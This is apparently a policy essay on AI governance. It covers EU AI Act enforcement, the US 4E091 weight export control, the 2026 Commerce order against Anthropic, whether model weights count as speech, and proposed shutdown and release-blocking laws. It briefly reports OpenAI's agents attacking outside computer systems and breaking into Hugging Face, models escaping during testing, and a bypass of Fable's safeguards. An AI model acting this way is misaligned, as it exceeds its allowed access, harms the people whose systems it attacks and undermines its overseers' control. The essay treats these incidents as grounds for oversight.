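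In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The article also questioned whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. This is unclear because the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more details (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model.

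Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses to 2027 and 2028, but the rules for general-purpose models stayed in force. From December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban depends on what a system does, so it applies even to systems with an open licence or a small training budget.

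Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. They and Meta must still obey the Act, and can expect more questions about how they comply. These four companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, and the AI Office has its weakest working relationships with them.

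### What the exemption rewards

The exemption probably persuades few companies to publish weights. It spares a large developer some paperwork and a representative's fee, but these savings are trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Meta has kept its user limit on Llama even though dropping it could have made the smaller versions exempt. It released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, but there is no sign that the Act was the reason. The savings matter more to a university or a small non-profit, so the exemption does more to help existing open developers continue than to create new ones.

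A company gains little by relabelling its model as open source, because the Commission looks at the terms rather than the label. Underestimating computing power is more tempting, because developers calculate the total themselves and the guidelines accept an error of 30 per cent. A model honestly reported at 9 × 10²⁴ operations might therefore have taken 1.17 × 10²⁵. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check such declarations.

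Some risky models get little supervision, but more because of the computing threshold than the licence. A closed model as large as R1 would not have to undergo safety testing either. The open licence adds to the problem by exempting developers from providing documents that could show the AI Office which smaller models it should designate. It also exempts Chinese and American developers of such models from having a representative in Europe whom the AI Office could contact.

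The EU could fix much of this without ending the exemption. It could ask open developers whose models took more than, say, 10²⁴ operations to train to name a contact and file a short form giving the total computation used and the results of any tests for dangerous abilities. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute already publish most of the figures needed to calculate that total. The test results would be new information, and if a developer reported none, the AI Office would have a reason to run its own tests.

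## Export controls on model weights: the US rule of January 2025

The US rule of January 2025 was meant to control where American companies could send their models' weights, whereas the EU's AI Act applies to models that companies offer in Europe. The Biden administration issued the rule a week before leaving office, and the government never enforced it. No other US rule has controlled weights as such.

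### What control number 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which civilian goods and technologies need an export licence and gives each type a control number. Since 2022 it has used these controls to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, extended the chip controls to the whole world and created a new control number, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models.

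A model fell under 4E091 if its developer had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it and had not published its weights. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. That many operations would cost roughly $220 million at Olmo's pretraining cost per operation. Few companies, if any, had released a model trained with that many operations when the rule came out.

The licence requirement applied worldwide, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains, and the Bureau planned to refuse licences for most countries. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and Britain, if they met certain security standards. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these standards were meant to let companies store and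 use the weights around the world without giving adversaries access. An American lab could run its model in its own secure data centre in Brazil, but it needed a licence to give the weights to a Brazilian bank.

Pretraining and fine-tuning both counted towards the 10²⁶-operation threshold, so a fine-tuned version of a controlled model remained controlled, however small the change. Under EU rules, by contrast, someone who makes only a small change to a model takes on no duties. The US control, 4E091, covered only weights, so foreign customers could still distil a controlled model by training their own models on its outputs.

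The Bureau excluded all open-weight models, however powerful, from the controls. It also excluded any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model, because there was little point in withholding it from foreign buyers who could download a better one for free.

### How one open release would have loosened the control

Suppose three American labs have closed models called Hazel, Juniper and Larch, and no open-weight model has been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Another company then publishes the weights of Maple, which took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. For simplicity, the table uses training operations as the measure of strength.

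| Closed model | Training operations | Before Maple | After Maple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Juniper | 3 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Larch | 8 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |

The release of Maple alone removes the export controls on two of the three models, without any decision by their owners or the Bureau. Maple's publisher could even be a Chinese company.

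This is reasonable if Maple can do everything that Hazel and Juniper can. But Juniper might be much better at finding software flaws, despite its smaller training run, because its developer chose better data. Conversely, DeepSeek's R1 rivalled a leading closed model but took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so by this measure its release would not have exempted any model from 4E091.

If the Bureau had compared models by ability, each new closed model would also have stayed under control for only about half a year. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier.

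### Why the government wanted it, and why it gave up

The control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, was what Calabresi and Melamed call an inalienability rule, because the state could forbid a sale that both the lab and the buyer wanted. It was an odd example because a lab that needed a licence to sell one copy to a bank in Warsaw could post the same weights publicly on Hugging Face without one.

The White House argued that hostile countries could use advanced AI for purposes including cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The control on weights also supported the chip controls, because running a frontier model takes far fewer chips than training one. A country that can't buy enough chips to train such a model can still run one if it gets its weights. The rule also helped to prevent theft by requiring labs to meet security standards before they could send weights abroad without a licence. Trade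 secret law gives labs too little reason to protect their weights from theft.

Industry and allied governments objected mainly to the rule's limits on how many chips most countries could buy. When Commerce dropped the rule, it said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, the investment writer Gayed (2026) also objects to the weight control, which he calls central planning. He says the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with non-American hardware suppliers.

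Cost is a convincing objection to the chip limits but not to 4E091, which would have affected only a handful of very rich companies. A better objection to 4E091 is that it would have delayed the spread of each model's abilities by a few months at most and did nothing about distillation.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. But 4E091 remained in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time, as Pillsbury noted, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule.

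### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

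Commerce acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

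The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately impose a licence requirement on a company with immediate effect. Commerce regularly sends such letters to stop particular chip sales to China. In this one, Commerce cited a regulation on foreign military intelligence but, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, did not explain what military intelligence use the models made possible.

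Using a model over the internet probably does not count as an export. A user in Paris who asks Claude a question gets an answer, but the weights stay on the server. The Harvard essay points out that the Bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The Bureau also said in 2016 that having potential access to a technology is not the same as receiving it.

Commerce's best reply is that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. This is a good argument for restricting accounts that send millions of requests, but a poor one for cutting off a translator who sends twenty a day. The essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

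4E091 was still formally in force in June, but it would not have helped Commerce much because it covered model weights, which Anthropic was not sending to its users. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign staff, who might include the researchers best able to fix the problem.

R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that the order did not stop an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad. Commerce lifted the restrictions before the end of June, and Anthropic put the models back into service, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The order had still shown that the government could take a closed model off the market in an evening, which it couldn't have done to an open-weight model.

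### Which controls remain

The Bureau formally repealed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips overseas. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

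The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure combining a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. One Nvidia H100 scores just under 16,000 points, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on 1,024 H100s. Without anyone needing a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to train a model like Olmo, but not nearly enough to train a frontier model.

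The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to stop companies from using overseas data centres to get around existing chip controls. The rule doesn't restrict who may use a finished model. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, but the bill does not appear to have become law.

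No rule specific to model weights now limits where an American company can send them. General export rules still apply, including restrictions on dealing with embargoed countries and blacklisted organisations. The Commerce Department can also send another letter like the one to Anthropic. Such a letter would have a stronger legal basis if it targeted a transfer of the weights themselves.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

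4E091 largely avoided a dispute over free speech because it did not restrict publication. A law against publishing dangerous weights would cause such a dispute, and courts would probably look first at two cases about encryption.

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon that people could not export without a licence. Posting a program online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that he needed official permission before he could speak. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit also ruled for him. But the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The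 panel had also ruled only on source code, which programmers write and read, and did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the version that a computer runs.

The other case, *Junger v. Daley*, was brought by a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, even though code also makes a computer do something. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They did not decide whether the government's restriction was justified, and sent the case back to the lower court.

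Weights look more like object code than source code. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

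The opposing argument is based on the choices developers make when building a model and on the model's outputs. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects social media companies' decisions about which posts to show. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) similarly argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails. It adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, including a model.

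Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file itself, because nobody reads 32 billion numbers to learn what the Allen Institute thinks. Researchers do study weights, for example to measure how much of *Harry Potter* they contain, but people also study engines, and that does not make selling an engine speech. Barthold's argument is stronger against a law aimed at a model's output, such as a ban on models that generate criticism of the government. People also use downloaded models to write and to find information, so a ban on publishing a model would restrict some speech even if the weights themselves are not speech.

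The result may depend on how strictly courts examine such a law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to protect it. Under the more lenient test that courts often apply to rules that don't target a particular message, it must show that the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing a model that had helped testers plan a biological attack could well pass the lenient test. A ban on every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would be harder to defend, because it would also cover harmless ones. If an equally dangerous Chinese model were already online, the government would struggle to show that even a narrow ban did any good.

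Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court decisions have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Mark and Scher are more optimistic about requiring developers to get approval before a release. They think courts would accept this requirement even if weights counted as speech, provided it included procedural safeguards for developers, but they expect Congress would have to pass a law first. They are less confident about classifying AI research as secret, because the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

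There is also a policy argument against restricting open weights. In August 2026, Microsoft published an industry letter whose signatories warned that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure (Microsoft, 2026). This is a good reason to keep most models open, but not to release one that has failed a test for biological weapons.

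### Powers to block or shut down a model

Two proposals in Congress would let the government act against a dangerous model no matter who owns it. A judge would not have to decide whether copyright covers the weights or whether a user accepted a licence.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the House bill on 23 July 2026, about a week after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut those models down. In certain emergencies, such as a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to switch off or limit its model. A company without a working shutdown mechanism could be fined up to $2 million a day, and a company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, the fines would take 75 days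 to equal the estimated $1.5 billion cost of a frontier training run. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it considers unsafe. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), companies could challenge a decision in federal court. They would also have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and neither this proposal nor the House bill appears to have become law.

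| Measure | What it controls | What it could do about an open-weight model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4E091 | Transfers of powerful closed models' weights | Nothing | Never enforced; repealed in November 2026 |
| Order against Anthropic | Foreigners' access to two models | Nothing, since it named only two closed models | Lifted in June 2026 |
| House bill | A running model, in an emergency | Stop the developer's own service, but not downloaded copies | Introduced in July 2026 |
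| Senate draft | The release of a new model | Keep the weights from becoming public, if the law covers the model | No text published by mid-September 2026 |

If the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also applied the House bill to hosting companies, the government could stop American firms from serving a dangerous open-weight model, but it could not stop people from running the model themselves. The government could use the power in the Senate draft early enough to make a difference for open weights. But the draft applies only to models with the most advanced capabilities, so it may not cover the best open-weight ones. Even if it did, the US government could not stop Moonshot from publishing a model in China.

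Either power could also be misused. Commerce acted against Anthropic through a private letter while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, but only after an independent assessment and with protection against political favouritism. The Senate draft's right to go to court would provide some of that protection. The negotiators still disagree about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on them.
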